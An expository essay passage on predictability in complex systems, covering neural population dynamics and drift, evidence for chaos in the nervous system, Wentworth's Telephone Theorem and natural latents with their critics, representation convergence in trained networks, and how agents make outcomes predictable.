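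The researchers assumed that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few patterns that the whole population shares:

x_i(t) = w_i1 z_1(t) + w_i2 z_2(t) + …

Here x_i is the activity of neuron i, the z's are the shared patterns and the w's are the neuron's weights. A new set of neurons has new weights, but the z's could be the same. For the primary motor cortex, the team used principal component analysis to reduce each day's recording to ten z's. They then looked for the linear transformation that best matched one day's z's to another's.

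In one monkey, the matched patterns from different days were 93% as similar as patterns from separate blocks of trials on the same day. Without matching, the figure was 38%. Results were similar in the other monkeys. The patterns also kept their relation to behaviour. In one example, a program used recordings from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, to identify the target before the monkey moved. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The program was right 73% of the time when trained and tested on the same day. On a different day, it was right 54% of the time with matched patterns but only 23% with the raw recordings.

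The matching step might make unstable activity look stable. To check, Gallego and colleagues distorted the patterns nonlinearly and found that they no longer matched well. Simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of movement also matched less well than the real ones. But the method would hide any linear change in the true patterns, and the monkeys made only one stereotyped kind of movement. The population activity can also be predicted two years ahead only if we know which target the monkey is about to reach for. We can't predict which target the monkey would choose if it were free to do so.

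Different individuals also share these patterns. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* compared four mice that reached for and pulled an object. Their patterns matched in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, and a program could use the activity of one mouse to decode another's hand movements.

### Drift in the neural code

Individual neurons can also change what they respond to over time, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues on mice that had learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed which maze locations they responded to most, and a decoder trained on one day became less accurate as more days passed.

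A simple artificial network shows how behaviour can stay the same while neural activity changes. Suppose an input x produces hidden activity h = W₁x and an output y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of connection strengths. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because A⁻¹ cancels A. But the hidden activity becomes Ah, so every hidden neuron may respond differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), such a network moved randomly among sets of connection strengths that gave the same output, and a decoder trained on its original hidden activity soon failed.

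The brain areas that read a drifting code face the same problem. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes the proposal that drift happens mostly in ways that don't affect the readers. For example, a cell that responds only to the summed rate of two neurons is unaffected if one rate rises by five spikes per second while the other falls by five. Alternatively, the readers may adapt. Micou and O’Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that much of the drift in the parietal and visual cortex comes in abrupt jumps by a few cells at a time, rather than in small random steps spread over all the cells. This makes it easier for an adaptive reader to keep up.

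According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, earlier work found that drift within a region resembles a rotation. It changes each cell's activity but preserves the distances and angles between the population's activity patterns for different situations. These distances and angles are therefore better variables to forecast than any one cell's preferences.

The cause of drift is disputed. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* surveys theories in which synapses keep changing after the animal has learned a task. The model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* produces drift using only changes in how easily neurons fire. *Changes in perceptual sampling* attributes part of the drift to changes in how an animal looks at the stimulus. All of these processes take days or weeks, so drift and the amplification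 of spikes within milliseconds are separate problems for prediction.

### From atoms to behaviour

In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson consider whether microscopic noise can make a person's behaviour unpredictable. Heat and quantum effects make the motion of atoms effectively random to any forecaster. This noise can disturb the molecules in a neuron, the neuron can disturb its local network, and the network can disturb the whole brain. If the dynamics are chaotic at every scale, the noise grows until it affects behaviour. But if they are not chaotic at some intermediate scale, the noise averages out there and does not reach larger scales. The important uncertainty would then come from the person's surroundings.

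Computers have a scale that is inherently free of chaos. Engineers design each bit to be 0 or 1 and not to flip at random, so the same program gives the same result from the same starting state. Heninger and Johnson think the brain has no such scale, because neurons have complicated internal dynamics. They concede that an unbroken chain is hard to demonstrate, but think it is likely in at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances.

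There is evidence of chaos in the nervous system at several scales. In the inferior olive of guinea pigs, a group of neurons that sends signals to the cerebellum, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. For larger groups of neurons, evidence comes from a 1998 experiment by Crevier and Meister on the retinas of tiger salamander larvae. When a light flashed fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second it responded to every other flash, so the pattern took two flashes to repeat, and above 12 it took four. Above 15 the responses became irregular and apparently chaotic. This repeated doubling is a standard route to chaos.

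Feedback can explain the doubling. A strong response temporarily makes the retina less sensitive, so the next flash produces a weak response, and by the flash after that the retina has recovered. The cells all skip the same flashes, so adding up their signals doesn't cancel the irregularity. Crevier and Meister did not fully confirm the chaos with standard measures. Heninger and Johnson also apply the salamander's frequencies to humans, but *Effect of contrast on the frequency response of synchronous period doubling* reports that human retinas show the first doubling at about 30 to 70 flashes a second.

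The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is weaker and comes mostly from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the 1980s researchers reported chaos in the EEGs of sleeping people. Later researchers added a check: they scrambled each recording to make copies that kept its mixture of frequencies but were otherwise random. If a test for chaos gives the same result for the scrambled copies, it hasn't detected chaos. Most recordings of the resting brain are hard to distinguish from filtered noise by this standard, though some contain structure that the copies lack.

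The evidence that EEGs of epileptic seizures are chaotic is weaker than Heninger and Johnson suggest. They accept that normal EEGs are ambiguous but call those of seizures "clearly chaotic". When James Theiler re-examined a seizure recording that others had reported as chaotic, scrambled copies of it gave closely matching results. *Modeling Brain Resonance Phenomena Using a Neural Mass Model* describes the question as controversial even for seizures, and *A new description of epileptic seizures based on dynamic analysis* reports that convincing proof of deterministic behaviour is still missing. Chaos is hard to identify in an EEG because the signal adds up the activity of 100,000 to a billion neurons under changing conditions, and chaos that involves many variables looks much like noise. Whether the signal is chaotic or noisy, a forecaster can't predict it exactly for long, but some of its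 statistics are reliable, such as the stronger rhythm of about ten cycles a second when people close their eyes.

### Where the chain holds and where it breaks

The lower links in Heninger and Johnson's chain are well supported. Synapses are unreliable, so random molecular events help determine whether a neuron fires, and London and colleagues showed that one extra spike leads to many others. The next link, from individual spikes to population activity, is weaker. In the balanced network, an extra spike changes which neurons fire but hardly affects the overall rate. In the monkeys, the same population patterns returned whenever the animals repeated a reach. For a practised movement, the population seems to average out most of the noise.

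But averaging only reduces noise, whereas a computer's bit removes it by returning to exactly 0 or 1. The average over a million independent neurons still has a thousandth of the noise of a single neuron. If activity above this scale is chaotic and errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the figure Heninger and Johnson give for seizures, the remaining noise would grow a thousandfold in three to five seconds. Averaging at a non-chaotic scale therefore only delays the effect of the noise if larger scales are chaotic, as they are in the atmosphere.

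Noise can also affect behaviour even when the dynamics aren't chaotic at every scale. If an animal is close to the boundary between two actions, a small disturbance can determine which one it takes. Sahoo and Snyder (2024), in *Neural Dynamics Underlying False Alarms in Extrastriate Cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that had to respond only when an image changed. The monkeys gave more false alarms when the population activity was less stable, and low stability predicted them on individual trials. This correlation doesn't show that microscopic noise caused the instability.

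Experiments that stimulate a few neurons test the link to behaviour more directly. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites evidence that rodents can detect a rapid train of spikes in a single neuron of the barrel cortex. Its model explains how a network can be this sensitive and still be stable overall, if neurons with many outgoing connections have few incoming ones. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used light to activate chosen neurons in mice and found that about 14 had to be activated for the animals to notice. Activating these neurons also suppressed their neighbours, as expected in a balanced network. Both experiments used far stronger disturbances than one random spike, so they don't show whether such a spike in the cortex can change a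 decision. Closer to the muscles, a single extra spike in the brainstem neurons that drive a rodent's whiskers does produce a detectable movement.

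## Theorems about which information survives, and their critics

A gas keeps its energy, a lineage of bacteria keeps most of its genome, and a monkey's cortex returns to the same activity patterns for years. The mechanisms differ, but in 2021 Wentworth published a theorem about what these cases have in common. He named it the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Almost none of the message reaches the end unless nearly every player passes it on nearly perfectly.

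### The Telephone Theorem

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the later versions. The theorem's one requirement is that each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it. The messages can be successive states of a box of gas, or successive layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer. Physical influences are local, so anything that reaches the thermometer from the toaster must pass through every layer.

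The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing Mₙ reduces a forecaster's uncertainty about M₀. It can only fall or stay the same from one message to the next. Since it can't fall below zero, it levels off. Once it is level, there are functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability one, and f(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. In an isolated gas, f and g can both be the total energy.

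In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang proves the result for variables with finitely many possible values. The main step is to write the information lost between two messages as

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

The right-hand side is what Mₙ would still reveal about M₀ to someone who already knew Mₙ₊₁. It is never negative, so information never increases along the chain. If it is zero, then for any two values mₙ and mₙ₊₁ that can occur together,

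P(M₀ | mₙ) = P(M₀ | mₙ, mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | mₙ₊₁).

The first equality holds because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ, and the second because the step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M₀. Let f(mₙ) be the distribution of M₀ given mₙ, and let g(mₙ₊₁) be the distribution of M₀ given mₙ₊₁. Then f(mₙ) always equals g(mₙ₊₁), which is the constraint in the theorem.

In many chains the information approaches its final level without reaching it. The loss at each step must still shrink towards zero, because the total loss can't exceed the information M₁ had. The constraint therefore holds more and more accurately along the chain.

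A small loss repeated at every step therefore eventually becomes total. If a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, it carries 0.92 bits of information about its starting value after one step, but only 0.013 bits after 100 steps.

### What chaos adds

The theorem doesn't involve chaos, and chaos alone can't cause the loss of information. In an isolated system with reversible laws, the chain of microstates preserves all the information, so f can be the whole microstate. Information disappears only if noise enters, either from outside or from quantum mechanics, but when the dynamics are chaotic, a tiny amount of noise is enough.

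In the baker's map, noise of about one part in a billion can erase all information about the starting point within 60 steps. Suppose the noise scrambles every binary digit after the 30th in both coordinates at each step. The map pushes the 60 digits that were originally undisturbed past the 30th place, where the noise scrambles them too.

A point that moves a fixed distance around a circle at each step is not chaotic. Under the same noise, its errors add up like a random walk and take around 10^18 steps to grow as large as the circle. The theorem gives the same final result for both systems, but for most purposes a forecaster can treat the position on the circle as conserved.

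### Copied strings and error correction

Information can also survive a chain in which every step adds noise. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts a piece of string to match the length of another, throws the old one away, cuts a third to match the second, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The variances add, so after n cuts the error in the length is typically √n σ.

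Suppose instead that the person cuts two new strings to match each old one, so that layer n has 2^n strings. The errors made at step k largely cancel in the average and contribute a variance of only σ²/2^k. The average length in layer n then has an error variance of

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^n) = σ²(1 − 1/2^n),

which stays below σ² however long the process continues. With σ = 1 millimetre, the single string is typically off by 10 millimetres after 100 steps, while the average of the doubled strings is off by less than 1.

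The same comparison can be made in bits of information. Suppose a forecaster initially knows the original length to within a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The single string provides 0.5 bits about that length after 100 steps and 0.007 bits after 10,000. The doubled strings always provide at least 3.3 bits.

Every cut is imperfect, so no exact constraint links one layer to the next. But the averages of the tenth and eleventh layers typically differ by only 0.02 millimetres, and later averages differ by less, so the average becomes a constraint in the limit. It converges only because the number of strings per layer keeps growing. If every layer had a hundred strings, each cut to match the average of the previous layer, the error after n layers would be √(n/100) σ, which grows without limit. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that holds only in the limit comes from averaging independent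 errors, but he has not proved it.

Error correction looks like a counterexample to the theorem, because information seems to disappear and then return. A listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, even a week later, and a scholar who forgets an idea can find it again in a book.

A layer includes everything through which the past can affect the future. A week after the conversation, the layer includes the speaker's memory as well as the listener's, so it still contains the word that the listener lost. If a complete layer contained no trace of the word, nothing later could recover it, because information about it never increases along the chain.

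Error correction is thus one way of producing a constraint. When a bit is stored in three copies, the majority value almost always stays the same from one step to the next. After 100 steps it carries about 0.81 bits about the original, compared with 0.013 for a single copy. But in the infinite limit both figures are zero, because the majority value also flips occasionally. A theorem about the limit therefore can't distinguish the two designs, although the difference is vital to a cell that has to last 100 steps.

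### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell requires neither the chain nor the infinite limit. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when two observers with different models of the world must share a concept. A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself observed, such as the bias of a coin.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

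- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: an observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. We can measure it from either region alone, and once we know it, the motions of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell attribute this independence to chaos, though they offer the gas as an intuitive example, not a proof.

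Their central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if Λ′ is constant for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

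To apply this to concepts, suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, any such variable Bob uses determines it. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can in principle calculate Alice's, though his model may be much more detailed than hers. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

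Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially accounts for its own relationship with the other. Alice's variable has to follow from either choice, so an observer must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She initially considers every possible bias equally likely. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The redundant variable is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The same side is nearly always more common in the second batch, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the variable. Almost all of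 this uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that either side could be more common in a batch.

The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so it guarantees that the bias determines the majority in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives a smaller error, about 0.04 bits. The majority is not a natural latent, because knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't explain why two batches from a heavily biased coin both contain, say, about 900 heads.

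### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts share a constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given its value. Many pairs have no such constraint. For example, if two coins land the same way 90% of the time, neither coin determines anything about the other. The only redundant variable is therefore a constant, and the coins are still correlated after conditioning on it.

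Slow variables are a more promising case. Suppose one component of a system almost certainly stays the same for T steps, while the rest becomes independent of its starting state in that time. Wentworth and Lorell expect the slow component to be an approximate natural latent between the system's current state and its state T steps later.

For example, suppose a particle moves at random inside one of two chambers, which it explores thoroughly within a hundred steps. At each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of passing through a hole into the other chamber. A forecaster looking 1,000 steps ahead can predict which chamber the particle will be in with 99.9% confidence, but nothing else about its position. Looking ten million steps ahead, the forecaster can't predict the chamber either. The Telephone Theorem's list would therefore omit the chamber. Natural latents can include it while it is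 useful, and the same should be true of the planets' quasi-integrals.

The theory also has a weaker, "stochastic" definition, which requires only that each part alone gives as good an estimate of the latent variable as both parts together. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a variable approximately meets the weaker definition, some variable also approximately meets the stricter one. In an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in that proof, and the problem is still open.

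### How much the theorems prove

Lang found the mathematics of the Telephone Theorem nearly tautological, though he thought it was interesting and the proof nontrivial. He takes the theorem to mean that uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing, after which each message supports the same forecast as the next. The proof supports this reading, since the function f is the forecast itself.

Wentworth values the theorem mainly as a guide to finding constraints. Calculating directly how one part of a large system affects a distant part requires adding up a vast number of possibilities. Looking for constraints means solving equations of the form f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁), which is usually much easier. This makes the theorem useful, but it doesn't establish how many constraints a system has, or whether it has any.

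The number of constraints matters because an abstraction is supposed to be a short summary. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work and pointed out that none of the theorems shows that the summaries are short, although he had described this as basically proven. Wentworth conceded the point. He had assumed from his experience with physics that there would be few constraints, and he now accepts that this may not be true in general. The gas whose molecules pass through each other is a clear counterexample, because it has one constraint for every molecule.

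He had also hoped to prove that, once the constraints are fixed, the remaining details follow an exponential distribution like the one Jaynes's rule gives for a gas. He could not prove this either, and he came to think it was probably false.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected to the infinite limit. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it has no detectable effect in another galaxy. Most useful concepts apply at such intermediate distances and times. Wentworth agreed, and said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The natural latents theorem, which allows for errors and needs only two parts, now answers much of this objection.

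Another objection is that the results depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1. We can learn which from either particle alone, so this information is redundant. If we instead describe the same pair by their average position and the distance between them, the information is no longer redundant. We can learn it only from the average, because the distance is near zero in both cases.

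Wentworth answers that physics favours some descriptions over others. Because influences are local, he argues, each variable should describe one place instead of mixing several distant ones. Jenner remained sceptical, since physicists routinely use centres of mass. Locality is a good guide for regions of a gas but a weaker one for the brain, where long fibres connect distant cells directly.

The theorems also count information that nobody can extract. Some mathematical functions scramble a message in ways that are reversible in principle but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message still contains all the information but is useless to the reader. The parity of the ring of cells under rule 150 has a similar problem, because misreading a few cells is enough to hide it. In *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly research updates, Wentworth lists the question of which representations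 are natural as one of the next problems to solve.

The review's last complaint was that Wentworth had presented the hypothesis as one to test empirically, but two years later had published no major test. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he wanted to settle the theory before attempting anything more polished. *The Plan* (2024) describes a later attempt to use natural latents to edit images, in the hope that each edit would change something a person would recognise as a single feature. Wentworth and Lorell chose the quickest method at every stage. After three to four months, the image editing did not work well, and they had learned little about why.

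### Survival and closure

The physicist Jess Riedel suggested closure as a different criterion for a good variable. Physicists value this property in the density, velocity and temperature of a fluid. Jenner recalled Wentworth saying he was deliberately looking for something other than closure.

The two criteria can select very different variables. In the Ehrenfest model, the number of balls in the left urn is closed, but the Telephone Theorem retains only whether that number started out odd or even. To forecast the next ten steps, we need the number itself. Similarly, closed equations describe how a draught in a sealed room dies away, but the theorem retains only the energy that the draught leaves behind as heat.

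Wentworth writes in the 2025 update that natural latents may show which variables belong in a large-scale law, but that they provide little information about the law itself.

### Whether different minds would agree

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different minds will arrive at roughly the same summaries, goes further than the theorems. He cares about this partly because he thinks human values concern latent variables, such as trees and people, rather than microstates.

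*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a system with unlimited memory doesn't need categories because it can treat every case separately.

The categories an agent learns also depend on its goals. The essay describes a game in which a player moves a cursor over a grid of 36 black or white pixels and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and another for black pixels in the central square and white ones around the edge. If memory is limited, the first player will probably learn the category "top half" and the second "middle square", although both see the same grid.

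Wentworth replied in the comments that differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. People can't see radio waves, for instance, but they found the concept useful once they had the science. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if minds with different goals or limits failed to converge, provided that their goals require general abilities and they have those abilities. In his view, a mind could manage without natural abstractions only if it had enormous amounts of computation or data. He also predicts that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so less capable minds would use different parts of that set rather than concepts that vary continuously.

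The pixel game is a weak test of this view because the colour of each pixel is independent of all the others. The grid therefore contains no redundant information for a natural latent to summarise, and the categories can come only from the scoring. The game does show that goals can make a category useful where the world provides none. Wentworth's condition about general abilities also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of ability.

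Human limitations may explain some of the patterns that look natural to us. Wentworth asks in the 2025 update why almost every technical diagram is made of boxes joined by lines. One reader replied that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C instead of −96 °C, because the diagram would need too many arrows.

Some concepts don't seem to depend on surviving physical information. Suppose someone wrote an account of an ancient battle, and all other evidence of the battle has since vanished. A historian can easily count the letters in the account but may no longer be able to detect whether it is accurate. Yet "accurate" is a good concept, and more useful than the number of letters. Numbers raise a related difficulty. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are lying on the floor, you can't tell from any one of them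 that there are three objects.

Wentworth agrees that not every human abstraction comes from chaos in physical systems. He suggests that the concept "accurate" summarises how a description relates to the thing described, within a mind that models both. His suggestion is plausible, but none of the theorems covers it.

### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can test the hypothesis on neural networks because they can examine the networks' internal representations directly. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. They checked whether different networks represent the same items as similar. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, although the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

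In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger agreement among networks that process text. Each network represents a text as a long list of numbers, and different networks produce different lists for the same text. The team trained a program to translate one network's lists into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. The translations had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the second network's own lists, where 1 is a perfect match. This could work only if the two networks arrange texts in much the same way.

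In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some of the earlier evidence was misleading, because common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even without real convergence. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

Even if the agreement between these networks is real, it may have arisen because the world has natural abstractions or because human concepts had already shaped the training data. Nearly all of the networks learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people took. Networks trained on measurements that people had not selected or labelled would provide a better test, though people would still have chosen the instruments.

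A network can predict accurately without having learned the concepts a physicist would use. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula the program found looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

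This result is consistent with the theorems. A planet follows nearly the same ellipse on every orbit, so a network can predict its position by continuing the curve, without calculating a force. The theorems concern information that persists, such as the size and shape of the ellipse, and they don't imply that a good forecaster will also discover the law that produces the orbit. But the result counts against a stronger version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which learning to predict a system well is enough to learn its laws.

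## Agents: predictable outcomes from unpredictable actions

The Telephone Theorem describes which information about the past survives. An agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, can also make part of a chaotic system's future predictable by acting on the system. In pinball, for example, the ball's path is chaotic, but good players score reliably.

Heninger (2023) calculates how fast the ball becomes unpredictable on a frictionless table with three round disks of radius R, at least a distance L apart. As with the billiard balls, a small error in where the ball hits a disk changes the direction in which it bounces, and by the next disk the error grows by a factor of at least 2L/R. With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball heading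 for the centre of the next disk could miss it completely.

Professional pinball players don't need to predict the ball many bounces ahead, because they catch it with the flippers and then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so the next shot starts with only the player's aiming error. Heninger acknowledges this technique, but concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces and that this limits skill. Critics reply that the technique defeats the conclusion about skill, because the calculation describes a ball that nobody touches. Heninger also notes that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back.

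### Correcting errors before they grow

Suppose an agent can measure a system and reset it to within an error δ, and can tolerate an error of Δ. Without further corrections, the error stays tolerable for a time T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), the usual prediction horizon. If the agent corrects the system at least once every T, the error stays below Δ for as long as the corrections continue, and the agent never has to predict further ahead than the next correction.

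When a person balances an object, small errors grow exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system, although balancing itself isn't chaotic. For a weight on top of a light rod, a small tilt grows by a factor of e in about 0.32 seconds if the rod is one metre long and 0.10 seconds if it is 10 centimetres long. A person needs about 0.2 seconds to react, and in that time the tilt grows 1.9-fold for the long rod and about sevenfold for the short one. This is why people can balance a broom on one hand but not a pencil. A machine with a fast enough camera and motor can balance both.

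Corrections also have to act on the quantities that the dynamics amplify. In Heninger's game, changing the ball's speed wouldn't help, because its path doesn't depend on its speed. The agent would have to push the ball sideways. With each bounce, it would also need to gain at least log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information about the ball's sideways position to keep its uncertainty from growing. The flippers can't reach the ball between the disks, so players avoid that part of the table.

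Chaos can also help a controller. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, calls chaotic systems "steerable" because they amplify weak pushes into large effects. If differences between two weather patterns double every day, a change one-thousandth the size of a typical weather system could grow to full size in ten days. But errors in the forecaster's data grow at the same rate, so nobody can work out which way a push smaller than those errors will send the weather. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but notes that they would have to adjust their actions daily.

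An agent can sometimes remove the instability instead of correcting its effects. If a motor shakes the pivot of an upside-down pendulum up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright. Small tilts then stop growing, so there is no need to measure them.

### Forecasting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Belief in Intelligence* that he can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, because Kasparov is a much stronger player. But Yudkowsky can predict that a game against a weaker opponent will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. In his second example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will reach the airport. If the friend lived in a different part of the city, they would take different turns to the same airport.

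Yudkowsky finds this remarkable, but one reader replied that all control systems work this way. If we set a thermostat to 20 °C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The actions are hard to predict because they have to cancel disturbances that are also hard to predict. As with the methyl tags in *E. coli*, the record of the disturbances ends up in the controller, for example in a heating bill that rises with cold nights or a driver's route that avoids closed roads.

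A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that coin tosses also produce a predictable total from unpredictable steps, although a coin isn't trying to do anything. But unlike a coin, an agent corrects for interference. A driver who goes the wrong way for ten minutes turns round to get back on course. If a cheat makes the first 1,000 of 10,000 tosses land tails, the expected share of heads falls from 50% to 45%, because the later tosses don't make up for it.

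In 2020 Alex Flint based a definition of optimisation on this resistance to interference. Flint's optimising system moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A team building a house qualifies because the builders will put a wall back up if someone knocks it down overnight. Balls bouncing around a billiard table don't meet this definition, since moving one of them changes where the others stop.

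Flint's definition also covers systems without agents, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. The ball's resting place is an attractor in the same sense as the attractors of the atmosphere. Flint treats the difference between systems with and without agents as one of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance.

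The definition also depends on how we describe the system. Because of Liouville's theorem, the target in an isolated system can be small only when described by coarse-grained variables, such as the position of the ball. Critics point out that a metal bar meets the definition, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern.

### Goals as real patterns

Flint's definition is about physical behaviour, but in everyday life we predict people by what they want and believe. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs and desires are real or just useful fictions. He argues that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. For example, a picture might consist of 900 black or white dots that form vertical bars, except for nine dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the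 exceptions takes far fewer, since about ten bits can locate each wrong dot.

Dennett's main example is a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells can work as a computer and run a chess program. An observer who recognised the program could forecast its next move by looking for the best one. Otherwise the observer would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. The shortcut is less reliable than the full calculation, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

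On this account, goals and beliefs are coarse-grained variables that leave most of the detail unspecified. Dennett notes that treating a chess player as a rational agent usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. If that leaves three equally likely moves each turn, a forecaster has one chance in 59,049 of guessing ten in a row, but may still be almost certain who will win.

Dennett also argues that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and both predict her well. They would sometimes disagree about what she will do next, but each would be right some of the time and dismiss their errors as noise. There might then be no further fact that determines which attribution is correct. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents applies only to observers who make the same predictions, so it can't guarantee a single correct account of what someone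 wants.

### What a goal leaves open

Knowing an agent's goal helps predict only the variables the agent steers. Knowing that a driver is going to the airport doesn't help a passenger predict which radio station the driver will choose. The agent must also be able to overcome the obstacles to its goal, which may include other agents. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available game points, and a player rated equal to the opponent 50%. Kasparov tries to win in both cases, but knowing this barely helps predict the result against an equal.

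An agent may also make itself unpredictable on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices, so the safest strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. An observer who knows the player's goal and strategy perfectly still can't predict the next move better than chance.

Traders remove patterns in market prices by exploiting them. If everyone expected a share to rise by 5% on Friday, they would buy it on Thursday, and the price would rise then instead. AI Impacts therefore suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to disappear once people find it.

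A market can fail to act like a single rational agent even when nobody can exploit its prices, as Wentworth explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Suppose a group of traders holds 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later holds 150 of each. An agent with fixed preferences about its holdings would now accept the same trades however it had acquired the shares. But the group might accept one Google share for an Apple share after one history of trading, and demand two Google shares after another, because the history determines whether traders who prefer Apple or traders who prefer Google have more of the wealth. The group's total holdings are therefore not a closed set of variables, and a forecaster also has to track who owns what.

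### Telling an agent from a thermostat

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A plumber and a stone that happens to be the right size can both block a pipe, but only the plumber is an agent by this definition. A plumber who knew the pipe was wider would use a bigger plug, while the stone would stay the same size.

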